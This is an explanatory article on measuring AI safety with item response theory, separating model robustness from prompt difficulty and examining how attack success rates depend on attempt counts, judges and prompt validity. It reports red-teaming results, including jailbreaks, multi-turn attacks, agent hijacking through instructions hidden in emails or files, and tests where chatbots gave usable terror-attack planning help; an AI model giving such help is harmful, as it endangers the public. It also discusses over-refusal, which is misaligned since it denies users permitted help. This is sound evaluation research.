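# Separating AI system robustness from test-prompt difficulty in safety benchmark scores

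## What a safety benchmark score measures

A safety benchmark uses a standard set of test prompts to measure how often an AI model behaves safely when someone tries to get harmful help from it. Most benchmarks report the result as a percentage, which depends on both the model's robustness and the difficulty of the prompts. A model that refuses nine in ten crude requests may refuse far fewer when a skilled attacker writes them, so a high score can come from a robust model, an easy test, or both.

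Examination boards face the same problem when one year's exam is harder than the next. Psychometricians, who study mental measurement, address it with item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate both the test-takers' abilities and the questions' properties from the same answers. In 2026, several research groups applied IRT to safety benchmarks, treating language models as the test-takers and prompts as the questions.

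### From responses to a single number

Safety benchmarks are built from red-team prompts, which a prompt writer (a person or another model) creates to draw an unsafe response out of the model being tested. A prompt can be a plain request for help with a phishing website, or it can hide the request inside a jailbreak, such as a role-play, an encoding or a string of odd characters that defeats the model's safety training. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, treats each prompt as a test question. Attacks that most models resist are easy questions, and attacks that only the most robust models resist are hard ones.

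The target is the system that the test scores for safety. It is often a product with several parts, though people usually call it "the model". *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three places where a refusal can arise: a provider's filter that stops the request before or during generation, the model's own written reply, and a filter on the finished text. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, the provider's filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts to Claude Opus 5, and the model wrote a refusal to a further 6.2%. Testing the same model without that filter therefore means testing a different target.

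A judge then labels each response safe or unsafe. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran eight benchmarks on up to 192 models, using the judge that each benchmark prescribes. AdvBench's judge searches for set phrases, HarmBench's is a language model and Do-Not-Answer's is a classifier. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reports similar variation across 76 red-teaming studies: 23 took their definition of harm from earlier work, 18 relied on an existing model, 12 on harm ratings and only three on human annotators. Some studies combined methods.

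A response can be safe without being a refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares models trained to refuse with models trained to give whatever help stays within safe limits, and the second group was at least as safe and more helpful. The score depends on the judge's label for each response, which is 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. The average of these labels is the fraction of prompts that the model handles safely. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) calls this fraction the safety score.

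Research on attacks instead reports the attack success rate (ASR), which is the fraction of harmful goals that the attacker achieved. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name is slightly misleading, because an attacker may make many attempts at each goal. The ASR equals 100% minus the safety score when there is one prompt per goal and one response per prompt. With more attempts, this no longer holds, and comparing ASRs requires additional conditions.

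*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) describes how HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, scores models on HarmBench, a set of 400 prompts meant to elicit harmful behaviour. Two language models grade each response on a five-point scale, and HELM averages the two grades. The tested model's HarmBench score is the mean of these averages over all prompts, and its overall score is the mean of its scores on five benchmarks.

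Stewart and colleagues also used a stricter count, in which a response passed only if both judges gave it full marks. Under this count, HELM's pool of models passed 92% to 94% of the prompts in three of the benchmarks, but 67% of those in HarmBench. The models were the same, so the gap comes from the prompts.

### Robustness and difficulty on one scale

Take two imaginary models, A and B, and two imaginary sets of prompts, E (easy) and H (hard). Give every model a number for its robustness, θ, and every prompt a number for its difficulty, b, on the same scale. A has robustness 1 and B has robustness 2. The prompts in E all have difficulty −1 and those in H all have difficulty 2. The simplest IRT model, the Rasch model, turns these numbers into the chance of a safe response:

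P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The chance of a safe response depends only on the gap between robustness and difficulty. A prompt's difficulty is defined as the robustness at which a model has a 50% chance of responding safely. If the model's robustness exceeds the difficulty by 1, the chance is 73%; by 2, it is 88%; and by 3, it is 95%. If robustness falls short by the same amounts, the chances are 27%, 12% and 5%. Plotted against robustness, these values form a logistic curve, an S shape that is steep in the middle and flattens towards 0% and 100% without reaching them.

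Suppose one team tests A on set E and another team tests B on set H. Ignoring chance variation, A scores 88% and B scores 50%, which correspond to attack success rates (ASRs) of 12% and 50%. B is more robust, as testing both models on both sets would show, but A appears much safer because a lower ASR is usually taken to mean a safer model.

| | Set E (difficulty −1) | Set H (difficulty 2) |
|---|---|---|
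| Model A (robustness 1) | 88% | 27% |
| Model B (robustness 2) | 95% | 50% |

B leads A by 7 points on the easy set and by 23 on the hard one, although the difference in robustness is the same. This is because the same difference in robustness changes a percentage less when it is near 0% or 100%. Odds are easier to work with. The odds of a safe response are the chance that a response is safe divided by the chance that it is unsafe, so 50% means odds of 1 to 1 and 95% means about 20 to 1. On set E the odds are about 7.4 to 1 for A and 20 to 1 for B; on set H they are 0.37 to 1 for A and 1 to 1 for B. B's odds are about 2.7 times A's on both sets. Taking the logarithm of the odds (the log-odds) turns that constant ratio into a constant difference. In the Rasch model the log-odds equal θ − b, so one unit of robustness always adds 1 to the log-odds, however easy or hard the prompts are.

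The compression of scores near 100% is a practical problem. Spagliardi and colleagues found that 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 0.95 on the Anthropic Red Team benchmark. In that range, a large difference in robustness produces only a small difference in score. On set E, for example, a model with robustness 5 would score 99.8%, compared with 95% for B.

A score of 88% fixes only the gap between robustness and difficulty, at 2. It fits a model of robustness 1 on prompts of difficulty −1, and equally a model of robustness 4 on prompts of difficulty 2. Adding the same amount to every robustness and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, so the scale has no natural zero, and robustness cannot be separated from difficulty using a single model's percentage. Separating them requires responses from several models to shared prompts, which the IRT estimation methods use.

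The example is simpler than real data. Prompts within a benchmark differ in difficulty and in discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of a safe response rises with robustness. The example also assumes that one number can describe a model's robustness to every kind of prompt, which may well be false for real models.

### Difficulty and severity

Here, a prompt's difficulty means how often models of a given robustness fail on it. Difficulty is separate from severity, which is how much harm an unsafe answer could do. A very severe request can be very easy to refuse. In *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test of models that take images as well as text, nearly every model family refused most strongly in two categories: child sexual exploitation, and suicide and self-harm.

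Mild requests can also rank as highly difficult. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined the 160 "harmful" prompts from an earlier jailbreak study, in which the prompts were first sent to the models without any jailbreak. The success rate without a jailbreak still ranged from 31% for one model to 52% for another, and it reached 80% to 94% in some categories, including adult content. One prompt in that category asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Such a prompt is extremely difficult by the definition above, because almost no model "resists" it, though it is hard to see what harm the answer would do. A high difficulty score alone therefore does not show whether a prompt is a clever attack or simply does not belong in the benchmark.

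Difficulty can also change while the subject stays the same. In October 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, published a test that put 627 requests about planning attacks to 134 models. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that a user who claimed to be a terrorist got a usable answer in just under 2% of cases, compared with 16.9% for one who claimed to be a safety researcher. If the pool of models were a single average model, changing the stated purpose from terrorism to safety research would add more than 2 units of difficulty, over twice the distance between A and B.

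A score can still include severity as a weight. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* describes how the same test scores models out of 100, weighting refusals by the severity of the subject. The pass mark is 90, and a model fails automatically if it gives one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. These weights reflect a judgement about which failures matter most, whereas difficulty is estimated from how models responded. Plain 0-and-1 coding leaves out severity, a loss that Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge in their own analysis.

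### How models come to face different prompts

The example of A and B matters in practice because evaluations mostly use different prompts. Different papers choose different benchmarks, and even papers that use the same benchmark may not use the same prompts. Stewart and colleagues analysed 398 HarmBench prompts, for example, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed 296. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* notes that safety institutes in different countries also use different assessments, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have complained about the lack of a common standard between the British and American institutes.

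Benchmarks also change over time. Once most models pass nearly everything, a test no longer separates them and its users move to a harder one. Tests of over-refusal, in which the prompts are harmless and refusing is a mistake, show this change. The models in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an older set, and 15.2% to 45.2% of those in the newer FalseReject. Some projects are designed to keep changing. In DynaBench, as Stanford AIMS Lab describes it, people keep the pool challenging by writing items that fool current models. Comparing a model's score on last year's set with its successor's score on this year's set then raises the same problem as comparing A's 88% with B's 50%.

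When attackers adapt to their target, the prompts differ even within a single study. An automated attack may tune its prompts on the model under test, which Chouldechova and colleagues call a direct attack, or on another model, which they call a transfer attack. Human-style conversation also adapts, since each new message depends on the last reply. *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports Cisco's tests of 15 commercial models with single prompts and with attacks spread over several turns. Google's Gemini 3 Pro went from an ASR of about 18% on single prompts to 73% in conversation. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high ASR on single prompts but the lowest in conversation, about 8%.

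A uniform rise in difficulty cannot produce that reversal, because in the Rasch model B scores higher than A on any set of prompts given to both. Either the conversations were harder for some targets than for others, or resisting a persistent attacker is a somewhat different trait from resisting a single message. We can't tell which from the two rates alone.

Language models can also write red-team prompts cheaply and in large numbers, but a stronger model may write harder prompts. If each model is tested only on prompts it wrote, switching models changes both the robustness and the difficulty.

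### What depends on the scores

Benchmark results are used in leaderboards, release decisions and marketing, according to Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. Stewart and colleagues add procurement guidelines and model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models. Developers have a stake in these results, and most public safety data comes from their own testing, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, an article on a tracker by the AI safety company Gray Swan.

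Unequal prompts most obviously distort comparisons between developers. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators randomly assigned two of the four to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and the other two to one about an attack on the electricity grid. All four gave usable information within 12 hours. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests did not support comparisons among the platforms. The reason, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), was that the platforms had faced different scenarios.

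In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models under what it calls identical conditions, using 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) lists 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is "universal" if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. Random assembly and expert guidance can still produce different attacks for different models, but that would not easily explain a gap of 448 to none.

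xAI, the developer of Grok, has documented a rule for release decisions. In its August 2025 risk management framework, xAI (2025) described training its models to decline requests with clear criminal intent as its most basic safeguard. The framework required an answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted queries for deployment, as quoted in the critical post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. The post objects that xAI did not specify whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks. In the framework that took effect in June, xAI (2026) still requires evaluations before public release.

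The objection about jailbreaks concerns difficulty, and the A and B example shows how much difficulty can matter. To stay below the limit of answering 1 in 20 queries, a model needs a safety score above 95%, or log-odds above 2.94, so its robustness must exceed the difficulty of the queries by more than 2.94. Model B passes on set E, where it answers 4.7% of the queries, but fails on set H, where it answers half. Passing on set H would require a robustness of about 5.

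## When attack success rates can be compared

An attack success rate (ASR) is measured on one set of prompts, sent a certain number of times, with the responses labelled by a certain judge. People usually quote it to support a broader claim, such as that one model is safer than another or that a new attack beats an old one. In a position paper on when an ASR can support such a claim, Chouldechova and colleagues begin with the example of a clinical trial. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new treatment and 40% of patients on the standard one are alive after three years. Those figures describe the patients in the trial, while the claim that the new treatment is better concerns patients in general. If the researchers had counted survivors after two years in one group and after three in the other, the comparison would be unfair however many patients took part. They argue that comparisons of ASRs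 often have this fault.

### What a success rate estimates

Statisticians distinguish the estimand, which is the quantity they want to know, from the estimate, which is the number they calculate from their data. An ASR is an estimate. Its estimand is the probability that an attack achieves a random goal from some population of harmful goals. Chouldechova and colleagues define this probability through a threat model, a term from computer security, with three parts:

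- The success criteria specify which responses count as undesirable for each goal.
- The goal distribution specifies which harmful goals matter and how common each one is.
- The conditions specify the attacker's resources, information and constraints, including whether the attacker can tune prompts on the target itself.

For one attempt with an unaltered prompt, the estimand is

P[ s(R, G) = 1 ]

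where G is a random goal from the distribution, R is the target's response, and s equals 1 when the response meets the success criteria. If the attacker has several attempts, the definition also needs an attempt rule, which turns the results of all the attempts at a goal into a single success or failure. (The paper's term for this step is aggregation.)

No test measures this probability directly. The benchmark's prompts stand in for the goal distribution, and the judge for the success criteria. The approach comes from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure contested concepts such as democracy. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed it for evaluations of generative AI in general.

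Chouldechova and colleagues then set two requirements for comparing ASRs. Conceptual coherence means that it makes sense to compare the two estimands. Measurement validity means that each ASR accurately measures its estimand. A comparison that meets both requirements is sound, but careful measurement cannot make up for a lack of coherence. A precise definition can still be a bad one, such as their example of defining undesirable behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus".

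Using the same procedure for two models is neither sufficient nor necessary for a fair comparison. If a developer trains a new version of a system on the benchmark's prompts, its score no longer measures the same thing as the old version's, even though the test is the same. Conversely, tests of toxic speech in Canada need different prompts in English and French, but their results can still be comparable if both tests use the same definition of toxic speech.

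Two random samples from the same distribution of goals estimate the same quantity even if they share no prompts, because their average difficulty differs only by chance. The imaginary sets E and H were not random samples from the same distribution, so model A's 88% on E and model B's 50% on H estimate different quantities.

### One attempt or hundreds

Most of the paper's evidence on coherence concerns the attempt rule. In a 2023 paper, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues compared their own attack with an established one on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and reported an ASR of 0.89 for their attack and 0.31 for the other. For their attack, they generated 392 responses to each prompt, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and counted a success if the judge accepted it. For the established attack, they generated one response per prompt.

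If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

A prompt with a 1% chance of success per attempt succeeds at least once in 392 attempts with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. The figures of 0.89 and 0.31 measure success over different numbers of attempts, so they cannot show which attack is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test. The established attack produces 500 candidate prompts on its way to the final one, so Huang and colleagues could have tried 392 of those and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked.

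To see how much the extra attempts mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated Huang and colleagues' experiment with the same 100 prompts. The original experiment had varied the decoding settings, which control how a model picks each next word. One of these is temperature, which makes the output more random when it is higher. The replication drew 49 responses to every prompt under each setting. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the single-attempt ASR stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. The pattern was less clear on the smaller 7B version, where the single-attempt rate also rose more noticeably.

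A second experiment used the 160 prompts of Junjie Chu and colleagues, who had tested 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 attempts per goal. Their baseline, the plain prompt without a jailbreak, got only one attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain prompts 50 attempts each on Llama 2 7B Chat at a temperature of 2.0, and the ASR was 0.83. The best jailbreak in the original study had scored 0.88 on that model, and most of the others had scored below 0.6. Because the two teams used different judges, the figures are only roughly comparable. Even so, a jailbreak with 50 attempts has to beat 50 plain requests before anyone can credit the jailbreak itself. (The 0.83 should not be read as a rise from the 0.2 of the first experiment, which used a larger model and other prompts.)

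A temperature of 2.0 is unusually high, but the same effect appears at an ordinary setting. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models, and sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B. With one response per request, the judges found no successes. With 100 responses per request, a language-model judge counted a success on 50% of the requests, and an informal reading by hand gave about 42%. A judge that only searched for refusal phrases gave 100%, partly because it accepted incoherent text, so more attempts also give a weak judge more chances to err.

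Nguyen and colleagues also found that changing the attempt rules could reverse a ranking. On another open model, Vicuna, one attack scored 32% with a single response per goal, and a second scored 64% with up to 25 responses. When the researchers allowed both attacks at most five responses per goal, the first scored 66% and the second 16%. The change also cut the second attack's starting points from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. The team did not repeat the runs to measure chance variation.

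### Why equal averages can diverge

Two more imaginary models, C and D, are tested on the same two prompts. An attack on C has a 20% chance of success per attempt on each prompt. An attack on D has a 40% chance on the first prompt and no chance on the second. Both models have an average single-attempt ASR of 20%. The table shows each model's expected ASR when one success within the given number of attempts counts as a successful attack.

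| Attempts per prompt | Model C (20% and 20%) | Model D (40% and 0%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 32% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 50% |

The attack success rate on D can never exceed 50%, because the second prompt never succeeds, however many attempts are made. More attempts can also reverse the ranking. If each attempt on C had a 15% chance of success with either prompt, C would look safer than D after one attempt (15% against 20%) and much less safe after ten (80% against 50%).

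Temperature had a similar effect in the replication on Llama 2 13B Chat. At higher temperatures, the chance of success fell for many prompts, but more prompts moved from practically zero to a small positive chance. The average chance barely changed, but the small chances added up over 49 attempts, so the ASR rose.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) saw signs of the same unevenness in tests of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. The tests hide malicious instructions in an email or file to divert the agent from its task. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes five malicious tasks, tested on an agent that used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, nearly all would have succeeded within 25.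 The 80% average means that some attacks had a far lower chance than the rest, and CAISI did find large differences among the tasks.

With enough data, researchers can use how the chance of success varies across prompts to predict how fast an ASR will grow with more attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces the growth to the prompts with very small chances of success. For any one prompt, the probability that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, but the average over many prompts shrinks much more slowly because the prompts left after the easy successes are the ones that rarely succeed.

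Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a forecast. They describe the per-prompt chances with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. When the number of attempts N is large, this gives

ASR after N attempts ≈ 1 − c × N^−α

The constants c and α come from the fitted curve, and a small α means that many prompts have a chance of success close to zero. Suppose that α is 0.4 and that 30% of the goals are still unmet after 100 attempts. Increasing the number of attempts tenfold multiplies the unmet share by 10^−0.4, or about 0.4, so 12% should still be unmet after 1,000 attempts and the ASR should rise from 70% to 88%.

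Feng and colleagues tested such forecasts on 159 HarmBench prompts, with three attacks, two target models and two judges. From 100 attempts per prompt, they predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which assumes each prompt's true success rate equals its observed rate, was off by 12 points. Under that assumption, a prompt with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed, but a prompt with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has a 61% probability of showing no success in 100 attempts and a 99% probability of at least one in 1,000.

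They also observed a reversal in practice against GPT-4.1-mini, where one attack had a lower single-attempt success rate than another but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts it led by 93% to 75%. The forecasts assume that attempts are independent, which would not be true of an attacker who learns from each refusal. A fitted curve also holds only for a particular combination of attack, target, judge and prompts.

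More attempts make a test harder to pass, much as harder prompts do. Model A had an 88% chance of responding safely to each prompt in the easy set E. If attempts are independent, its chance of ten safe responses in a row is 28%, almost the same as its 27% for one attempt on the hard set H. For model B, the chances are 62% for ten attempts on E and 50% for one attempt on H. Ten attempts on E are therefore about as hard as one on H for A, but easier for B, so adding a fixed number of difficulty units cannot correct for the extra attempts.

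### Choosing an attempt rule

An attack usually counts as successful on a prompt if at least one attempt succeeds, but *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts it only if all k attempts succeed. For a prompt on which each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k succeed is p^k, so the ASR falls as the number of attempts rises. With two attempts per prompt, C has a higher ASR than D under the usual rule, 36% against 32%. When the same responses are scored under the stricter rule, C's ASR is 4% and D's is 8%, so C looks safer instead of D.

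Attacks with adjustable settings require a similar choice. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran one attack in nine configurations against Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 100 HarmBench prompts. The best configuration had an ASR of 69% and the average was 40%, while at least one configuration succeeded on 88% of the prompts. For a second attack, with 36 configurations, the corresponding figures were 81%, 16% and 100%. They want researchers to publish all three numbers, since most papers report only the best configuration or a few selected ones.

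Chouldechova and colleagues found that "Top-1 ASR" means the share of goals on which any variant of the attack succeeds in one paper, and the success rate of the single best variant in another. Maple and colleagues' first attack would score 88% under the first definition and 69% under the second. Many papers define the ASR ambiguously, and the code released with them often omits the calculation. Nobody can convert one version into the other unless the researchers saved the result of every attempt.

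Which rule to use depends on the threat. If attackers can retry easily and a single harmful answer is enough, the measure should count success in any of many attempts, and CAISI recommends repeated tests for such cases. If a provider suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests, few attackers could make the 1,000 attempts that some success rates assume. Nguyen and colleagues propose a curve that shows the ASR at each number of attempts, together with the same curve for plain requests. This seems the best option when the threat is uncertain, because readers can pick the number of attempts that fits their own case. Attacks compared at the same number of attempts can still differ in effort, because some need far more computation per attempt than others.

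### "Harmful" prompts that are harmless

Two studies can use the same attempt rule and still report misleading attack success rates. The rates lack measurement validity when the judge's verdicts don't follow the success criteria, especially if the judge errs more often on one model's responses than on another's. They also lack validity when the prompts don't represent the goals the researchers meant to test.

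Chouldechova and colleagues examined the second problem in 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had written, ten for each of 16 categories of prohibited use. Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks in the "Political Activities" category had an ASR above 0.80 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI's policy explicitly prohibited such activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political prompts with the version of the policy that was probably in force at the time, which barred users from political campaigning and lobbying, including producing campaign material for specific demographic groups. They judged that complying would clearly violate the policy for one prompt, clearly not violate it for two, and be borderline for the other seven.

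Many of the ten prompts ask whether the model can do something, without naming a candidate, a cause or an audience. When asked for help with a high volume of campaign posts, Llama 3 requested more information, which breaks no rule. When asked for persuasive telephone scripts, it wrote a generic greeting with blanks for the speaker's name and office. It refused the one clear violation, a prompt asking how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages. An attack success rate above 0.80 in this category is therefore weak evidence that models break the policy.

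Invalid prompts distort comparisons between models as well as individual scores. If a request is harmless, answering it is not a safety failure, but a judge that equates compliance with harm labels the answer unsafe and gives a model that refuses a better score. A test set with many such prompts will therefore rank an over-cautious model above one that tells harmful requests from harmless ones.

A harmless question and an ingenious attack can both get a high difficulty score, so someone has to read the prompts to tell them apart, and even that is not always enough. Several of the seven borderline cases depend on whether general advice counts as "facilitating" a campaign, the word used in OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend settling such questions before the test by writing down the success criteria and then checking that an answer to each prompt would meet them.

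### Difficulty without an estimate

Studies often compare a model's ASRs across categories of harm and conclude that it is more vulnerable to, say, hate speech than to adult content. Chouldechova and colleagues object that nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the prompts in different categories. If one category's prompts are much harder than another's, the gap could come entirely from the prompts.

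The researchers accept comparing a system's attack success rates between two categories only when the prompts in each category represent the harmful requests that people actually send to a deployed system. The rates then measure how often the system misbehaves in each category in real use. Differences in difficulty are part of what the researchers want to measure here, because users send easier requests in some categories than in others. Benchmark prompts rarely come from such a sample. Their writers choose them by rules of thumb, and the difficulty can depend on who writes them.

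The framework does not correct for differences in difficulty. Its estimand is an average over all the goals in a distribution, with no term for the difficulty of an individual prompt. Researchers can use the framework to reject the comparison of A's 88% on set E with B's 50% on set H. To show from those results that B is more robust, they would also need to know that the prompts in H are 3 units harder than those in E.

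## Estimating robustness and difficulty from the same responses

Researchers can measure how much harder set H is than set E if both models also answer some of the same prompts. Suppose A and B both answer a third set of prompts, C, and A responds safely to 73% of them and B to 88%. Researchers can combine these results with A's 88% on E and B's 50% on H to place both models and all three sets on one scale.

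### Solving the example by hand

Since the log-odds of a safe response equal θ − b in the Rasch model, each percentage gives one equation.

| Result | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| A on E: 88% | 2 | θ(A) − b(E) = 2 |
| A on C: 73% | 1 | θ(A) − b(C) = 1 |
| B on C: 88% | 2 | θ(B) − b(C) = 2 |
| B on H: 50% | 0 | θ(B) − b(H) = 0 |

The log-odds on C are 1 for A and 2 for B, so B is more robust by 1 unit. A's two results show that C is 1 unit harder than E, and B's two results show that H is 2 units harder than C. H is therefore 3 units harder than E, a difference that could not be calculated from the attack success rates alone.

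The four equations contain five unknowns, so one value can be chosen freely. Setting C's difficulty to 0 gives the values behind the example: a robustness of 1 for A and 2 for B, and difficulties of −1 for E and 2 for H. Any other choice, such as 10, would fit just as well because it shifts every value by the same amount. Researchers therefore choose by convention. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), for instance, makes the difficulties average zero. If the three sets were the same size, that rule would give A a robustness of 0.67 and B 1.67, which keeps the gap between them at 1.

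Without set C, we have only two equations for four unknowns. We can set the zero of the scale by giving E a difficulty of −1, which gives A a robustness of 1. B's robustness then equals the difficulty of H, and any value fits the data. If H is as hard as E, B's robustness is −1 and A is safer, but if H has a difficulty of 2, B's robustness is also 2 and B is safer. B is safer only if H is more than 2 units harder than E, and we can't tell from the two percentages whether it is. Testing more prompts from E and H would not help, because it would only make the estimates of 88% and 50% more precise.

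The comparison between A and B comes entirely from C, but A's result on E still shows where E lies on the scale. A new model tested only on E that scores 50% must have a robustness of −1, which is 3 units below B, although the new model and B have no prompts in common. Comparisons linked in this way include chance errors. If C contains 100 equally difficult prompts and each model answers each one once, the estimated gap between A and B has a standard error of about 0.4, so a true gap of 1 could easily be estimated as 0.5 or 1.5. The calculation also assumes that C is equally difficult for both models, which may not be true of real shared prompts.

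### The Rasch model and the 2PL

Researchers usually write the Rasch formula more briefly as

P(safe) = σ(θ − b)

where σ, the logistic function, turns log-odds into a probability. Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, published the model in 1960. According to raschmeas.info's *The Rasch Paradigm*, he started from the observation that more able students do better on the set tasks, and he knew about logistic growth models and the theory of data summaries through his association with the statistician Ronald Fisher. Elo ratings in chess use the same formula, with the opponent's strength in place of the question's difficulty. A chess player can get a rating from any schedule of opponents, provided that the opponents have ratings too.

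In 1968 Allan Birnbaum added a second property for each question, in a book by Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick that became a standard work on test theory. The result is the two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL:

P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here a is the prompt's discrimination, the steepness of its curve. The Rasch model is the special case in which a is 1 for every prompt. The table shows the effect of discrimination for a prompt of difficulty 1.5, halfway between A and B.

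| Discrimination | Model A (robustness 1) | Model B (robustness 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44% | 56% |
| 1 | 38% | 62% |
| 3 | 18% | 82% |

A prompt with a discrimination of 3 might be a jailbreak that works on nearly every model below a certain level of safety training and hardly any above it. A prompt with a discrimination of 0.5 might be an ambiguous request, where the label depends mostly on the model's style or the judge's interpretation. If a prompt's discrimination is near zero, a model's response to it provides almost no information about robustness.

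Under the 2PL, which of two prompts is harder can depend on the AI system. Suppose one prompt has difficulty 0 and discrimination 0.5, and another has difficulty 1 and discrimination 2. System A has a 62% chance of responding safely to the first and a 50% chance of responding safely to the second. For system B, the chances are 73% and 88%. The second prompt is harder for A but easier for B, even though its difficulty parameter is higher. This cannot happen in the Rasch model, where all the curves have the same slope and never cross.

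Richer versions of the model include the 3PL, which adds a floor to the probability of passing, and the 4PL, which also adds a ceiling below 100%. The floor was originally meant to account for students guessing correctly on multiple-choice questions. It could make sense for a safety prompt if a lenient judge sometimes passes a harmful answer. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found some evidence for a floor on HarmBench, but on the other seven benchmarks the 3PL did not improve the fit enough to justify its extra parameters.

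Language researchers adopted these models fairly late. The earliest uses cited in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) date from 2016 and involve selecting informative test questions. In 2019, John Lalor and colleagues replaced human test-takers with "artificial crowds" of machine-learning models, an arrangement the safety studies also use.

### Two assumptions

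The 2PL shares the Rasch model's assumption that one number describes an AI system's robustness. Spagliardi and colleagues give a possible exception: a system can resist direct requests and still be vulnerable to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the system reads. If A resists role-plays better than B does, but B resists encoded requests better than A, their order depends on the mix of prompts. Shared prompts cannot fix this, because the order would still depend on whether those prompts were role-plays or encoded requests.

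They also assume local independence, meaning that once we know a model's robustness and the prompts' properties, its response to one prompt doesn't help us predict its response to another. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of its textbook, gives shared context as a common cause of violations. Red-team sets often reuse one jailbreak template for many requests. Suppose that 50 prompts use the same role-play, and that it works on a model either every time or never. The 50 responses then provide only as much evidence as one, but the formula treats them as independent, so the standard error is about seven times too small. Researchers can look for such clusters by checking whether responses to pairs of prompts are still correlated after accounting for robustness.

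### From a table of responses to estimates

Prompts within a real benchmark differ in difficulty, and each model often answers each prompt only once. The data form what Stanford AIMS Lab calls a response matrix, with a row for each model, a column for each prompt and a 1 or 0 in each cell. A cell is empty if the model never received the prompt. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also left out responses for which the judge returned no valid score, and dropped every prompt on which all models got the same label because such a prompt provides no information about how those models differ.

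Any proposed set of robustness, difficulty and discrimination values gives each filled cell a probability. Under local independence, multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood, the probability of the whole table under the proposed values. Maximum likelihood estimation searches for the values that make the observed table most probable. The product leaves out empty cells, so the method works when models have answered different prompts, as long as enough prompts overlap.

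Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a version called marginal maximum likelihood, which estimates the prompts' properties before the models' robustness. It treats the models as a sample from a population whose robustness follows a bell curve. For each row, the program calculates the likelihood at many levels of robustness and averages the results, giving more weight to levels near the middle of the curve. These averages depend only on the prompts' difficulties and discriminations, which the program adjusts until the product of the averages across all rows is as large as possible.

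By convention, the bell curve has a mean of 0, which fixes the scale's zero, and a standard deviation of 1, which fixes its unit. The 2PL needs the unit fixed because doubling every robustness and difficulty while halving every discrimination leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The Rasch model already fixes the unit by holding every discrimination at 1. Because the convention ties the scale to the models in the study, a robustness of 0 means average for that group, and the same model's estimate falls if the group gets safer. Spagliardi and colleagues therefore warn against reading fitted difficulties and discriminations as intrinsic properties of the prompts.

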